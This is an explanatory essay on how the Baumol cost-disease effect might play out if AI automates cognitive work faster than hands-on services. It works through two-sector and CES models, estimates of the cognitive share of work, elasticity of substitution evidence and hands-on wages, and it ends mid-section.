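# The Baumol effect when AI automates cognitive work faster than manual services

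## What the Baumol effect is and why AI raises the question again

The Baumol effect, or cost disease, is the rise in the relative price of a service whose productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's. Productivity means output per hour of work, and a relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another, such as plumbing in units of software. The effect is named after the economist William Baumol, who developed the idea in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen, to explain why orchestras and theatres kept running short of money. Economists have since applied it to schools, hospitals, child care and many other services that governments pay for.

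The Baumol effect is topical again because AI now does a good deal of cognitive work, meaning work that can be done entirely through a computer. Machines do far less hands-on work, which requires physical presence and includes plumbing, care, surgery and classroom teaching. If cognitive work becomes cheap and hands-on work does not, the Baumol effect seems to imply that plumbing will become more expensive and plumbers may become richer. Whether they do depends on a condition in the original theory that may not hold with AI.

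### The string quartet

Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the financial troubles of theatre, opera, music and dance to the technology of live performance. A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes three hours of labour because it needs four players. In a passage reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they wrote that nobody had managed to reduce that figure much, whereas manufacturers had found ways to cut the labour in a car. Output per hour across the economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century. If a car maker raises pay by 2 percent while its workers produce 2 percent more cars, its labour cost per car stays the same, but an orchestra that gives the same raise spends 2 percent more on each concert.

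The orchestra has to raise pay because its players have other options. Marketplace's *What 18th century music can teach us about the 21st century economy* gives the example of a bassoonist. Playing a piece from 1729 takes the same skill and time today, but nobody could hire a bassoonist at a 1729 wage, because the player would get another job. Patti's *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation for a quartet that takes 2.66 hours of labour. It cost $3.02 at the average wage of 1826, which was $1.14 an hour, and about $70 at a later average wage of $26.44.

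An hour of labour had become worth more in other uses, but the players had not become worse at anything. Rushton, in *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, therefore finds "cost disease" a funny name for a shift in relative prices that happens only because a society is getting richer. The society can still afford its teachers and nurses, though they cost more relative to goods such as cars and microwave ovens.

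### Baumol's two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the argument into a model of a whole economy. He sorted activities by the role labour plays in them. Manufacturing is an example of what he called a progressive activity. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In nonprogressive activities, such as teaching or live concerts, the labour is more or less the product, and cutting it looks like cutting quality. Baumol granted that the difference was one of degree. Recording and broadcasting, for instance, had greatly raised musicians' productivity, though not in the concert hall.

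The model has three assumptions: labour is the only cost; workers can change sector, so an hour of work earns the same in both; and pay keeps pace with productivity in the progressive sector.

Suppose a radio and a plumbing repair each take an hour of work, and both trades pay $20 an hour. The radio and the repair then cost $20 each. Now suppose productivity doubles in the radio factory but stays the same in plumbing.

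1. An hour in the factory makes two radios. Factory pay rises to $40 an hour, and the labour in each radio still costs $20.
2. Plumbers could earn $40 in the factory, so plumbing firms have to pay $40 to keep them.
3. A repair still takes an hour, so it now costs $40.

One repair used to trade for one radio and now trades for two. This ratio doesn't depend on the dollar amounts. If pay had stayed at $20, repairs would have stayed at $20 and radios would have fallen to $10, so a repair would still trade for two radios.

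If both sectors pay a wage w, and an hour of work produces A_G units of the good or A_S units of the service, then unit costs are w/A_G and w/A_S. The wage cancels when we divide one by the other, so the cost of the service relative to the good is A_G/A_S. If A_G grows by 2 percent a year and A_S does not grow, the relative price of the service rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in about 35 years.

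How much plumbing gets done depends on the customers. If they spend a constant share of their income on repairs, the number of repairs stays the same while the number of radios grows. If they are more sensitive to price than that, the number of repairs falls. Baumol expected some services to disappear or become luxury trades, as fine hand-worked furniture already had. But suppose that people always want one repair for every radio, and that 50 of 100 workers are plumbers at the start. After factory productivity doubles once, 67 workers have to be plumbers, after two doublings 80, and after three 89. Total output grows by 33 percent with the first doubling, 20 percent with the second and 11 percent with the third. Factory productivity grows as fast as before, but a shrinking share of people work in the factory, so with a constant labour force the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards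 zero.

### Relative price, real wage and relative wage

Forecasts about plumbers often conflate three claims: that the relative price of plumbing will rise, that plumbers' real wage will rise, and that their relative wage will rise. A real wage is the amount of goods and services a worker's pay can buy. A relative wage is one group's pay divided by another's.

In the example, the relative price of a repair doubles, and the real wage rises by less. A household that wants one radio and one repair first had to work two hours to buy them ($40 at $20 an hour) and now works an hour and a half ($60 at $40 an hour), so an hour's pay buys a third more of this bundle. All of the gain comes from radios. An hour of a plumber's pay still buys one repair, so a plumber who spent everything on other people's hands-on services would have gained nothing.

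The relative wage does not move at all. Plumbers and factory workers earned the same before the change and earn the same after it, because Baumol's model has them free to swap jobs. Dropping the assumption of equal pay, with w_S for the wage in the service and w_G for the wage in the factory, gives

relative price of the service = (w_S / w_G) × (A_G / A_S).

Baumol set the first factor to one, so in his model repair prices climb because the second factor changes. Rising repair prices therefore don't show that plumbers are earning more relative to other workers.

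Plumbers' pay can rise relative to factory workers' pay only if something keeps factory workers out of plumbing, such as a licence, a long apprenticeship or a lack of aptitude. Baumol mentioned a "sealed off" labour market only as an unlikely way of holding service pay down, but barriers to entry can also hold pay up. However, he expected some mobility in all labour markets in the long run, and a gain in relative pay that depends on a barrier lasts about as long as the barrier does.

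### The elasticity of substitution and the CES function

Plumbers protected by a licence gain on other workers only if people still want plumbing badly once everything else has become plentiful. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one input or product with another when their relative price changes. If plumbing becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to software, and people respond by using 0.5 percent less plumbing relative to software, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call the two complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

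The usual way to build this into a model is a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With R for cognitive work and N for hands-on work, total output Y is

Y = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The number a, between zero and one, sets the weight of cognitive work, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The elasticity is 0.5 when ρ is −1 and 2 when ρ is 0.5, and it approaches one as ρ approaches zero. R and N are amounts of work done, whether by people or machines.

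If an hour of each kind of work is paid what it adds to total output, the price of hands-on work relative to cognitive work is ((1 − a)/a) × (R/N)^(1/σ). When the elasticity of substitution σ is low, the exponent 1/σ is large, so an increase in cognitive work (R) relative to hands-on work (N) steeply raises the relative price of hands-on work.

The table shows what happens when every cognitive worker produces twice as much, manual productivity stays the same, and nobody can change occupation. The two kinds of work start out equal in quantity and weight, and the real wage is measured in units of total output.

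| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price of hands-on work | Relative wage of hands-on workers | Real wage of hands-on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4.00 | × 2.00 | × 1.78 |
| 1 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 1.21 |

The relative price and hands-on workers' real wage rise in every row. Their relative wage rises only when the two kinds of work are complements. When they are substitutes, it falls, even though nobody can enter hands-on trades. At an elasticity of 0.5, part of the gain in relative pay comes from an 11 percent fall in cognitive workers' real wage. Each of them produces twice as much, but the extra output lowers the price of their work.

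At that same elasticity, if hands-on work (N) is fixed, even an unlimited supply of cognitive work (R) can at most double total output. Hands-on work has become a weak link, or bottleneck, meaning a necessary task whose scarcity limits total output however abundant the other tasks become.

### Why cognitive work is the part that races ahead

This arithmetic doesn't explain why R should grow faster than N. The popular explanation is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that sight and movement have evolved over something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are not yet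 good at it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the idea to jobs in the United States, using features such as tacit knowledge and the abundance of data.

The paradox is a weak basis for a forecast, however. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks that remain are bound to show the pattern. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning solved much of it around 2012 and 2013. It seems safer to assume that the current gap between cognitive and manual automation could close than to treat it as a law.

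The gap between the automation of cognitive work and of manual work is already large. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often human reviewers find the result at least good enough for a paying client. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By November the best score was 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, where the other models with a score reached between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. Some of the rise may reflect more generous set-ups, since the July leader had a budget of up to $150 a project and its rivals had $50.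 Completing a project is also not the same as holding a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, and the leaders earned 65 percent of the marks on average. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Robots can do many physical tasks in limited settings, but Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

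### What differs when AI does the work

The usual forecast applies Baumol's model to these facts. AI makes knowledge workers more productive, so their pay rises, and pay then rises for everyone who could have become a knowledge worker. Marketplace's account of the bassoonist ends with this forecast. The table above also assumes that each cognitive worker produces twice as much and collects the full value of the doubled output. That assumption describes a tool reasonably well, but it poorly describes a system that does the work by itself, because R then doubles without anyone in a cognitive job having more to sell.

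This example replaces the radios in the earlier one with office reports. An hour of work produces one report or one repair, and both trades pay $20 an hour. An AI system then starts producing reports of the same quality for $1 each, so a person who still writes one report an hour can charge only $1 for it. No plumber will leave for that job, so plumbing firms have no reason to raise pay, and report writers move into plumbing instead. If enough of them do so to push the hourly plumbing wage down to $10, the relative price of a repair rises from one report to ten. The plumber's wage also rises tenfold relative to that of anyone still writing reports by hand. But the plumber's real wage falls slightly if the household buys one report, one repair and $20 worth of housing whose price has not changed, because paying for all three used to take three hours of work and now takes 3.1.

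Crowding is the fall in hands-on pay that occurs when displaced cognitive workers move into hands-on jobs. Baumol's original argument did not include it. His progressive sector also shed workers, but wages there kept rising, and employers elsewhere had to match them.

Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, expects AI to make services such as dog walking much more expensive by setting off a boom that creates new, well-paid work. If installing air conditioning in data centres pays $150 an hour, a technician will not repair a home unit for less. He writes that the classic effect requires growth in total output and opportunity, not just higher productivity in one industry relative to the others. Siegler, in *Alloway's Antidote To Baumol's Cost Disease*, describes the opposite case, crediting it to Tracy Alloway, a host of the podcast Odd Lots. If AI raises productivity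 in many sectors and workers there do not share in the returns, the Baumol dynamic will not hold and might even reverse. AI may also bring rapid productivity growth to some services that previously had little. Siegler adds that law, accounting and medicine, whose fees have long risen, could now become cheaper.

Earlier machines also replaced people. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes work by Huben Liu, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller, who matched the text of patents from 1850 to 2024 against descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. From 1910 onward, occupations whose tasks overlapped more with new technology generally had weaker employment growth. But employment growth benefited when technology took over only a small subset of an occupation's tasks, because workers could concentrate on the rest. This second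 case suits Baumol's model. The team finds that AI affects white-collar cognitive work almost exclusively, whereas older technologies affected a mix of manual and cognitive work.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) draws a more optimistic lesson from history. Farming once employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers and now employs less than 2 percent, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold since the late 18th century. Machines made food cheap, and spending shifted to work that machines did badly and people still did. On this view, workers should hope that AI greatly outperforms them, since a machine only slightly better than a person takes the job without making the product much cheaper. The report example partly supports this argument, since the plumber's household would be even worse off if a report cost $5 instead of $1.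 But people who left farming could move into factories and offices, where productivity and pay kept rising, and it is less clear that a displaced analyst could find comparable work.

Economists who model the question tend to find two opposing effects on wages, which Körding and Marinescu call the scale effect and the reallocation effect in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*. The scale effect raises wages because more AI output makes physical work more valuable, while the reallocation effect lowers them because more workers in physical jobs have to share a limited stock of equipment and buildings. Often the scale effect is stronger early and the reallocation effect later, so wages rise and then fall, but Körding and Marinescu stress that this is a possibility, not a prediction. The outcome depends largely on how readily virtual output can replace physical output,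 known as the elasticity of substitution between them.

A second elasticity, easily confused with the first, measures how readily AI replaces human labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) splits AI's effect on wages into a productivity effect, which raises them, and a displacement effect, which lowers them. In its calibration, the two cancel at an elasticity of about 3. Somewhat below that value, wages rise even as labour's share of income falls, because output rises faster than pay. A high value of either elasticity is bad for workers, but for different reasons, and an estimate of one cannot be used for the other.

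Displaced workers also face barriers between occupations. Fan (2026) observes that AI affects occupations with similar tasks together, so a data analyst who loses work finds that the most similar jobs are shrinking too. The analyst then has to look for work that requires different training. As long as few people make that move, hands-on workers keep their pay advantage. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) treats the point at which cognitive workers begin to find manual jobs worth seeking as a critical threshold in the development of AI, separate from the point at which AI matches people on benchmarks.

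## Dividing work into cognitive and hands-on, and judging how far one replaces the other

Quantifying these effects requires knowing how much of today's work is cognitive and how readily cognitive work replaces hands-on work. In the CES function, these are the weight a and the elasticity of substitution σ. Neither has an agreed value. Between 13 and 70 percent of work in the United States counts as cognitive, depending on the definition, and published figures for the elasticity range from well below one to about 13.

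### How much work is cognitive

Dingel and Neiman (2020) made the best-known count in the first months of the pandemic. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* uses O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes almost 1,000 occupations. It rules out home working for any occupation that meets one of 15 conditions, such as that its workers spend most of their time walking or running, wear protective equipment most of the time, or use email less than once a month. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of US wages. The share of jobs is smaller in poorer countries, and is below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey.

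Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because their conditions catch only features that clearly prevent working from home. The method classes 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the figure by about six percentage points. Schools were teaching remotely at the time, so the classification was a sensible guide to who could keep working in a lockdown, but it is a much worse guide to whether a classroom needs an adult in it.

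For a 2025 Epoch AI essay on automation, Matthew Barnett had the language model GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET by whether a person could do it remotely, and he checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled about 34 percent of tasks as doable remotely. However, only 13 percent of occupations had that label on all five of their most important tasks, and 18 percent had it on all of their top three.

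Barnett's 34 percent and Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent measure different things. Dingel and Neiman classify whole occupations, whereas Barnett counts individual tasks, so his total includes the paperwork of nurses and electricians and leaves out the site visits of architects. In 13 percent of occupations, all five of the tasks considered can be done remotely. That share would be below 1 percent if remote tasks were spread randomly across occupations, and 34 percent if they clustered perfectly. Cognitive tasks therefore do cluster, but probably more than half of them belong to occupations that also require someone to be physically present for something important. Barnett attributes the gap between his result and the earlier one to lower standards during the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services that they would not normally have considered adequate.

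In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) measure physical work rather than cognitive work. In a 2023 government survey, 29.6 percent of workers had to use their feet or legs and 34 percent did not use a keyboard. Manual occupations account for 44 percent of employment but only 30 percent of earnings, because they pay less than average.

Their definition of physical work is broader than any of these measures because it also includes surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching. The manual occupations in their data exclude the education and healthcare-practitioner groups, which contain teachers and surgeons. Adding those two groups raises physical work to about 56 percent of employment and 46 percent of earnings. These shares are closer to what the definition implies, though somewhat too high, since the added groups also include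 librarians and radiologists, who do a good deal of work on a screen.

These counts measure which work someone could do through a computer, not what AI can do. Barnett assumes that this is roughly the work AI will automate, but some of it may stay with people for legal reasons or because customers want a person to be responsible. The cognitive share is therefore better read as the amount of work open to AI than as a forecast of how much AI will automate.

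### How to split a mixed job

Most of the disagreement is about jobs that combine cognitive and hands-on work. Dingel and Neiman's method classifies nearly all construction and repair jobs as hands-on, which is reasonable for determining who can work from home but overlooks the cognitive part of a plumber's work.

Suppose a plumbing job takes four hours. The plumber spends half an hour on the quote, the parts order and the invoice, half an hour finding the fault, and three hours driving, opening up the wall and fitting the new pipe. The paperwork is cognitive. The diagnosis is only partly cognitive, because someone must run the tap and look behind the panel, but interpreting what they find could be done over a video link. If interpretation takes half of the diagnosis time, the cognitive part of the job is 45 minutes, or 19 percent.

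If AI does the 45 minutes of cognitive work in a four-hour plumbing job at no cost, the job takes three and a quarter hours, and the plumber can complete 23 percent more jobs in a week. Further improvements in AI don't increase that gain, because they don't speed up the fitting. Classing the whole job as hands-on overlooks the gain, while treating it as partly automated and expecting it to become steadily cheaper as AI improves overlooks the limit.

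A task counts as cognitive if someone could do it to the normal standard through a computer. In the CES function, a is the cognitive share of income at the start, so each task should be weighted by the time it takes multiplied by the pay for that time. A plain count of tasks gives writing an estimate as much weight as installing a bathroom. Barnett's 34 percent is a plain count, and since jobs that people can do from home pay more than average, the true income share is probably higher. Even weighting by hours and pay is imperfect. A plumber earns more than a labourer partly because he knows what is wrong with the pipes, so the 15 minutes of interpretation may account for more of the bill than its length suggests.

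### What the division and the elasticity imply for output

To see how much this matters, measure R and N relative to their present levels, so that both start at one. At an elasticity of 0.5 the CES function becomes

Y = 1 / (a/R + (1 − a)/N).

As cognitive work R grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and output approaches N/(1 − a). If a is Barnett's 34 percent and hands-on work doesn't change, output can rise to at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its present level. This ceiling is one divided by the hands-on share, so it depends heavily on how that share is measured.

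| Measure of the division | Cognitive share | Ceiling on output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with all five main tasks remote | 13% | × 1.15 |
| Remote tasks | 34% | × 1.5 |
| Wages in jobs that people can do from home | 46% | × 1.9 |
| Earnings outside manual, education and healthcare-practitioner occupations | 54% | × 2.2 |
| Earnings outside manual occupations | 70% | × 3.3 |

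These ceilings assume that displaced cognitive workers do nothing. Suppose instead that 34 of every 100 workers are cognitive, AI displaces them all, and half of them take hands-on jobs. The hands-on workforce grows from 66 to 83, or by 26 percent, and the ceiling rises from 1.5 to 1.9 times present output (1.26/0.66). If all 34 took hands-on jobs, the ceiling would be 2.3 times present output. Both figures assume that the newcomers are as productive as existing hands-on workers, which is optimistic for the first few years.

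The result is very different with an elasticity of 10, which makes the exponent ρ equal to 0.9. If cognitive work grows a thousandfold, R^ρ is about 501, and the sum in the bracket is 0.34 × 501 + 0.66, or about 171. Raising that to the power 1/0.9 gives an output of about 303 times the present level. It hardly matters any more whether displaced workers move to hands-on jobs, since output rises by only about 0.1 percent if half of them do.

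The next table fills in the values between, with a cognitive share of 34 percent and a fixed amount of hands-on work.

| Elasticity | Output if cognitive work grows 100-fold | Output if it grows 1,000-fold | Ceiling on output | Relative price of hands-on work after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | × 3.7 | × 6.1 | × 42 | × 2,150 |
| 1 | × 4.8 | × 10.5 | none | × 1,000 |
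| 2 | × 16 | × 130 | none | × 32 |
| 4 | × 26 | × 241 | none | × 5.6 |
| 10 | × 31 | × 303 | none | × 2 |

The millionfold rise in the first row comes mostly from the collapse in the price of cognitive work. Measured in units of total output, the price of hands-on work in that row rises by a factor of only about 2.3.

Raising the elasticity from 4 to 10 changes output little, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 2 changes it enormously. At an elasticity of 0.9, output can eventually reach 42 times its present level, but even a thousandfold increase in cognitive work raises it only to six times. Over the next few decades, an economy with an elasticity slightly below one would therefore look much like one with an elasticity slightly above one.

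Barnett illustrates an elasticity of substitution below one with farming, whose share of the economy shrank as it became more productive, and an elasticity above one with British textiles, whose share grew in the Industrial Revolution. His scenarios use elasticities of 0.5 and 10 and give remote work a 34 percent share. They assume that half of displaced workers move to in-person work and that tens of billions of digital workers supply 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work. He concludes that US output would roughly double in the pessimistic case and grow more than tenfold in the optimistic one, which he considers more likely.

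### Three indirect estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and hands-on work, so Barnett uses three indirect estimates of about 13, about 4 and 0.5.

The figure of 13 comes from the pandemic. US output fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although roughly a third of workers had switched to remote work and many others had stopped working. Barnett argues that such a sudden shift would have reduced output far more if remote and in-person work were strong complements. He fitted a CES function to US data since 2008 and got an elasticity of 12.9, which he advises readers to take "with a huge grain of salt".

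Barnett also offers a different explanation of the same data. Perhaps much work could always have been done remotely, and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. In that case, the data reflect a high cognitive share rather than a high elasticity. He thinks the distinction hardly matters, because automating remote work would have a very large effect either way. This conclusion is too hasty, because at an elasticity of 0.5, even a cognitive share of 70 percent lets output rise only 3.3 times, which is large but far less than a hundredfold.

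In a published reply to Barnett, a critic raised two further problems, both of which push the estimate up. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so we can learn little from their success about the tasks that did not move. The US government was also spending heavily to support output, which makes the economy look more adaptable than it was.

The trouble goes deeper than bias, because the pandemic mostly changed where people worked. An analyst who writes a report at the kitchen table has moved a cognitive task from one building to another, and no cognitive task has taken the place of a hands-on one. Careful studies of home working measure this same change of place. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, estimate an elasticity of 3.6 between full days at home and full days at the office, with a 95 percent confidence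 interval from 1.002 to 6.105, for workers whose jobs allow both. (They call the two kinds of day complementary, by which they mean that one does not replace the other perfectly. By the usual definition, 3.6 makes them substitutes.)

Eberly, Haskel and Mizen also find an elasticity above one between home and workplace tasks. They estimate that output in six rich countries fell by about 13 percent in the pandemic and would have fallen by about 23 percent if firms had been able to use only what was in their workplaces. This supports Barnett's point that economies adapt better than people expect, but it doesn't show how much extra cognitive work would make up for a loss of hands-on work. Dingel and Neiman, whose count started much of this work, warned in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home* that there are "likely important complementarities" between jobs people can do at home and jobs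 they cannot.

Barnett's figure of 4 is an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, roughly workers with and without a college education. Economists have studied this elasticity for decades because it helps explain how the supply of graduates affects their pay. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) pooled the published estimates and corrected them for journals' tendency to favour certain results. They estimated a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2, with smaller values for developing countries.

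This result looks much more reliable, but an earlier draft of the same research reached the opposite conclusion. In that draft, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues used 729 estimates from 76 studies and concluded that the elasticity in the United States was between 0.6 and 0.9, whereas their revision put it above one. The conclusion changed partly because many studies estimate the inverse of the elasticity, which is how much relative pay falls when relative supply rises. An inverse of 0.25 corresponds to an elasticity of 4, and an inverse of 1.25 to an elasticity of 0.8, so a moderate correction to the inverse can reverse the conclusion.

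Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates would only partly apply to cognitive and hands-on work. Surgeons and teachers are highly skilled but work hands-on, while many call-centre workers without degrees do cognitive work. Graduates and non-graduates also compete for many of the same jobs, which raises the elasticity between them. The estimate is therefore little help in judging whether an unlimited supply of legal memos could replace a roof repair.

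Barnett uses food to set a pessimistic value for the elasticity. A starving person has little use for extra refrigerators, so food and other goods should be about as hard to substitute for each other as anything in the economy. Researchers often set the elasticity between them at around 0.5. The critic traced this number to a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed a range of 0.34 to 0.6 rather than estimating it, so the true value could be below 0.5. With a 34 percent cognitive share, reducing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.34 lowers the ceiling on output from 1.5 to 1.24 times the present level.

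Kording and Marinescu also choose the elasticity by analogy, noting that no direct measurement exists. In their wage model, discussed in the next section, they set it at 0.6, the middle of the range for capital and labour in US manufacturing, because they see capital as similar to a physical input and labour as similar to intelligence. They try values from 0.5 to 0.9 as well. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that the physical actions of machines and the cognitive input that directs them are complements, and focuses on how far AI can replace people within the cognitive part.

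The argument for a value below one therefore rests largely on how production works. Kording and Marinescu point out that a meal takes a cook as well as a recipe, and that better teaching materials still need a teacher to deliver them. They note that learning suffered during the lockdowns, and that school districts that taught remotely did significantly worse than others. This evidence is more relevant than the fall in output during the pandemic, because schools actually tried to replace an in-person service with a virtual one.

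### Why a high elasticity may not last

Even if someone measured the elasticity today and got 10, it wouldn't follow that a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would raise output 300 times. A measured elasticity describes how people respond to a small change from current conditions, but the CES function applies the same elasticity to changes of any size. Barnett's critic built a simple model to show how badly this extrapolation can fail.

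The model has two kinds of firm, which the critic calls accountants and bricklayers. Take an economy that starts with 34 units of accounting and 66 units of bricklaying, each of which takes an hour to produce. A unit of accounting needs 45 minutes of cognitive work and 15 minutes of hands-on work, and a unit of bricklaying needs the reverse. Inside each firm these proportions are almost fixed, with an elasticity of 0.01. Customers, however, switch between the two products extremely readily, with an elasticity of 44. (The names shouldn't be taken too seriously, since nobody wants a tax return in place of a wall.)

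1. AI makes cognitive work a little cheaper. Accounting uses more of it, so the price of accounting falls relative to bricklaying.
2. Customers switch to accounting. The economy as a whole now uses much more cognitive work, although no firm has changed how it works. Someone who looked only at the totals would calculate an elasticity of about 10.
3. As AI gets cheaper still, nearly all customers end up buying accounting, and there is hardly anyone left to switch. The only substitution still possible is inside the firms, where the elasticity is 0.01.
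4. Every unit of accounting continues to need 15 minutes of hands-on work. The economy has 58 hours of it, 8.5 from accounting and 49.5 from bricklaying, which is enough for 232 units of accounting.

Output rises from the original 100 units to a limit of about 230, however much cognitive work AI supplies. An economist with perfect data from the early stage would have forecast 300.

The starting numbers in this example imply a cognitive share of 42 percent, not Barnett's 34. Starting with 18 units of accounting and 82 of bricklaying gives 34 percent, and the same reasoning then puts the ceiling at about 2.6. The result depends far more on how much hands-on work remains in the most cognitive product. In another version of the critic's model, accounting firms are 99 percent cognitive, and output grows about 50 times even though the proportions inside the firms are just as rigid. The disagreement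 with Barnett is therefore about how much hands-on work remains in cognitive industries. His finding that few occupations are remote in all their main tasks suggests that the amount is often not small.

The constant elasticity is a special case. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) studied how changes in one industry spread to others through a network of suppliers and customers. They showed that if every firm and household in the network has the same elasticity, then the elasticity between any two basic inputs, such as two kinds of labour, equals that common value, whatever the network's shape. When the elasticities differ, as they plainly do in the real economy, the overall elasticity is a kind of average whose weights shift as spending shifts.

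The critic also cites the elasticities that Baqaee and Farhi use in their main model of the US economy as a sign that bottlenecks are likely. They set the elasticity at 0.9 between the products of different industries in household spending, 0.5 between a firm's labour and the inputs it buys, and 0.001 between those bought inputs. At 0.001, a car maker practically cannot make up for missing tyres with extra steel. All three elasticities are below one. If cognitive and hands-on work combined in the same way, the shortage of hands-on work would soon hold back output.

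But Baqaee and Farhi chose these numbers to study fluctuations over one to four years. They took them partly from other researchers' estimates, stressed the uncertainty, and tested several alternatives, including one that raised the lowest elasticity to 0.2. They also checked whether the model reproduces how much industries' sales fluctuate relative to the whole economy. It comes fairly close if workers cannot change industry. If workers can move freely, which they consider the better assumption for longer periods, the fluctuations are too small. The numbers are therefore good evidence that firms struggle to rearrange production quickly, but weaker evidence about a 20-year adjustment to AI. They also don't separate cognitive from hands-on work, since purchases from a law firm and from a haulage company both count as bought inputs.

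### New substitutes for hands-on work

Over longer periods, people also invent new substitutes. Coey (2025) argues that substitutability can change, because a large productivity gap creates a large reward for anyone who can apply the more productive sector's gains to the less productive one. If plumbing costs a thousand times as much as software, many people will look for ways to replace plumbing with software.

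Music is again the obvious example, since almost all the music people hear now is recorded. ArtsJournal's *Orchestras and cost disease* (2014) cites the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that people who say orchestras suffer from cost disease look only at the concert hall, and leave out better and cheaper recordings, home sound equipment, online distribution and cheaper travel for tours. An 1870 estimate of the elasticity of substitution between live music and manufactured goods could not have included the gramophone, because it had not yet been invented.

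Recordings did not replace concerts, though. Skidelsky (2024), in *The Enduring Appeal of Live Performance*, argues that people go to concerts because nobody has automated them, and describes a 2018 performance in which a hologram of Maria Callas, who died in 1977, sang with a live orchestra. Coey accepts that technology cannot, by definition, satisfy a demand for real people, and thinks a lot depends on how widespread that demand is. It is presumably strong for carers and teachers of small children but weak for plumbers, since most customers have no particular wish to meet one. By this reasoning, plumbing is more exposed than care to a substitute, if someone can find one.

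Finding a substitute for hands-on work is harder than the musical example suggests, because a recording gives listeners most of what they want from a concert, but no digital file can fix a leak. Some apparent substitutes only move the hands-on work to another person. If an AI assistant talks a householder through replacing a tap, the plumber loses a job, but someone still spends an hour under the sink. The assistant has replaced the plumber's cognitive skill but not the hour of hands-on work. A fitting that clicks together in five minutes would reduce the hands-on time itself. Remote medicine falls between these cases. A video call can replace a clinic visit for a rash but not for a broken arm, and Barnett notes that official statistics may miss any loss in quality when doctors switch to remote care.

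Kording and Marinescu also write that technical progress may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity. In the critic's model, the elasticity falls as cognitive work becomes abundant, because the easy substitutions run out. The history of recorded music shows the opposite effect, with invention adding new substitutions. The fall can happen as fast as AI gets cheaper, since it only requires customers to use up the options they already have. New substitutions have to wait until someone designs a product, builds it and persuades people to accept it.

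For the next few years, an elasticity below one seems the safer assumption, perhaps between 0.5 and 0.9. Values above one deserve real weight in a forecast of two decades or more, which should not rely on a single number. Running the calculation once at 0.5 and once at 2 covers most of what is in dispute. Choosing between 4 and 13, the subject of much of the argument about the pandemic data, adds almost nothing.

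## Working out hands-on wages when displaced workers can change jobs

We can calculate the price of an hour of hands-on work from just a cognitive share and an elasticity, but a plumber's earnings also depend on how many other people become plumbers. The calculation is easiest to follow if we first assume that nobody changes jobs, then let displaced workers move into hands-on work.

### If nobody can change jobs

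Suppose AI adds to the supply of cognitive work while people in cognitive jobs produce as much per hour as before. An hour of their work then earns the new, lower price of cognitive work, so the relative wage of hands-on workers equals the relative price of what they do:

relative wage of hands-on workers = ((1 − a)/a) × (R/N)^(1/σ).

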